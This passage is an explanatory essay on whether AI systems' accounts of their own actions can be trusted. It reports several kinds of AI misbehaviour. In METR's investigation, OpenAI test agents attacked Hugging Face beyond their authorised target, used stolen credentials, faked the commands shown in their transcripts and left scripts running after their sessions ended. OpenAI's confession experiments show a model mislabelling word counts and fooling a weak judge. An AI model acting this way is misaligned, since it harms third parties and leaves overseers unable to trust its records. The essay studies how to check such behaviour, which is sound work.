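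The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions but initially missed a set of them. It later examined those and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Asking the model in a new conversation wouldn't have revealed the incident, because the January session wouldn't have been in its context. Anthropic has since engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

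### An investigation without an interview

METR had already investigated a larger case. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They worked from three sources:

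- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board they weren't supposed to have;
- about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including their written reasoning;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of data called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete this way. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

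If someone had asked one of these agents for its reason, it might well have said that the scorer checked transcripts. That could have been an accurate report of what the agent believed, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The investigators learned this because they could compare the agents' reasoning with how the test worked.

The transcripts also contained reasoning that the agents had written before anyone accused them. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," which suggests it recognised the limit on what it was allowed to do.

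The evidence about motive is less clear. METR had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. The analysts found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89. These categories overlapped, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The agents' behaviour supports METR's conclusion more strongly. They could already calculate the flags, and some had set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the message board after their own runs had ended.

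Even the records weren't entirely reliable, because in about 7% of the transcripts agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique but couldn't rule out subtler uses. To check that the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Having two sets of records also helps reveal tampering, because an agent that alters its transcript may leave a message on the board that contradicts it.

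There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. Its analyses tended to adopt the perspective of whichever agent they covered. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR didn't interrogate the main model, but it still had to rely partly on a model's account of what other models had done.

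OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry. METR couldn't examine, for instance, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. It could report what the agents did in more detail than any interview would have provided, but only for the period and questions OpenAI allowed.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has also tried to make models' reports about themselves more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model from that year:

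1. The model answers the user, and a reward system scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A system message, which comes from whoever operates the model, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties.
4. A separate model scores the confession for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a violation costs nothing.

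In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it reported that it hadn't met the requirement, which a reader could confirm by counting the words.

Asking a model for a confession avoids some of the problems with asking an agent why it panicked. The request is worded the same way whether or not anything went wrong, and it mostly concerns whether the model followed instructions, which others can often check.

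Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, not of violations, so it doesn't show how likely a violation is to go unreported. The model would have failed to report about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in 50 cases out of 100, but 44% if it did so in only 10.

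OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this is because an honest account, with evidence, is easier to produce than a convincing false one. That explanation is plausible for confessions about word counts but less convincing for confessions about motives, because a false account of a motive can be just as simple as a true one and there are no known right answers to check it against.

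OpenAI found that when confessions failed, the model had usually misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or failed to detect its mistake. Confessions would therefore be of limited use to the patient who asked about ibuprofen, because a chatbot that wrongly treats the combination as safe wouldn't detect an error to report. The company calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

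In January 2026, Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI published a follow-up explaining the idea. They compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where a model can report itself, collect a reward and keep whatever it gained from misbehaving (quoted in Willison, 2026). They hypothesize that this will teach models to confess as honestly as possible.

People often believe a human confession because few people invent crimes to their own disadvantage. OpenAI deliberately removes that disadvantage for its models, so the credibility of their confessions depends instead on whether the judge can tell accurate admissions from invented ones. If the judge rewarded any admission that sounded thorough, a model could learn to confess to things it hadn't done.

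### Interviews before retirement

Companies also ask models what they want. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to interviewing its models before retiring them and recording any preferences about how it develops and uses future models. It didn't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed mostly neutral views about its retirement, but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then drew up a standard procedure and published guidance for those users.

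When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, the model expressed an interest in continuing to share its reflections. Anthropic suggested a blog, the model agreed enthusiastically, and the company set one up. The suggestion was a mild form of leading question. We can't tell from one reply whether Opus 3 would have agreed just as enthusiastically to a podcast, or to no further publication at all.

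Anthropic also trained the character whose preferences it was recording. If a company trains a model to be gracious, the model's gracious answers about its retirement are mainly evidence that the training worked. People's upbringing shapes their preferences too, and we don't usually dismiss them for that reason. But parents can seldom adjust a child's answers as directly as Anthropic could adjust the model's, and Anthropic also conducted the interview and published the results.

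A better interview would test whether the preference stays the same when the questioning changes. Interviewers could ask in many separate conversations, suggest one option in half of them and the opposite in the rest, and have Opus 3 choose between publication and other things it claims to value. If it chose publication whichever option the interviewer suggested, that would be some evidence of a stable preference, though it would not settle whether the preference matters morally.

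### Checking the answers

Different kinds of self-report need different checks:

| What the system reports | Example | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| An action | It deleted the database | A log that the system can't edit |
| A fact about the outside world | A rollback won't work | The documentation, or an attempt |
| A belief it held at the time | It thought the target was simulated | Restarts from the transcript with different evidence |
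| A motive | It panicked | Restarts with the supposed cause removed, though often nothing can settle it |
| A company's plans | xAI is fixing the problem | Someone with authority at the company |
| A preference | It would like to go on writing | Repeated choices under opposite suggestions |

Asking the same model again adds little if the second question contains the first answer, because the model may stay consistent with it. A different model isn't fully independent if it has learned from similar text or, as in METR's investigation, tends to accept the first model's account. Checking an agent's actions and beliefs requires records, so whoever runs the agent has to keep its activity logs, its prompts, the model version and details of the tools it could use. Outsiders also need access to these records, since a company that investigates its own model has an interest in the result.

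Asking can still be useful even when the answers are unreliable. A reply can point an investigator to something worth checking, such as a command or a file, even if the investigator doesn't believe the reply. Asking can also be right when a model's preferences might matter morally and would be easy to satisfy. For example, publishing a support page for attached users is probably worthwhile whether or not Sonnet 3.6 wanted anything.

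Weak self-reports can save reviewers a lot of work when there are too many answers to read. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 10,000 answers contain hidden violations, and that its confessions flag 60 of them along with 200 harmless answers. Reviewers would find 60 violations by reading the 260 flagged answers, but only about three by reading 260 answers picked at random. They should also read a sample of the 9,740 answers that the agent reported as clean, since these would contain the other 40 violations.
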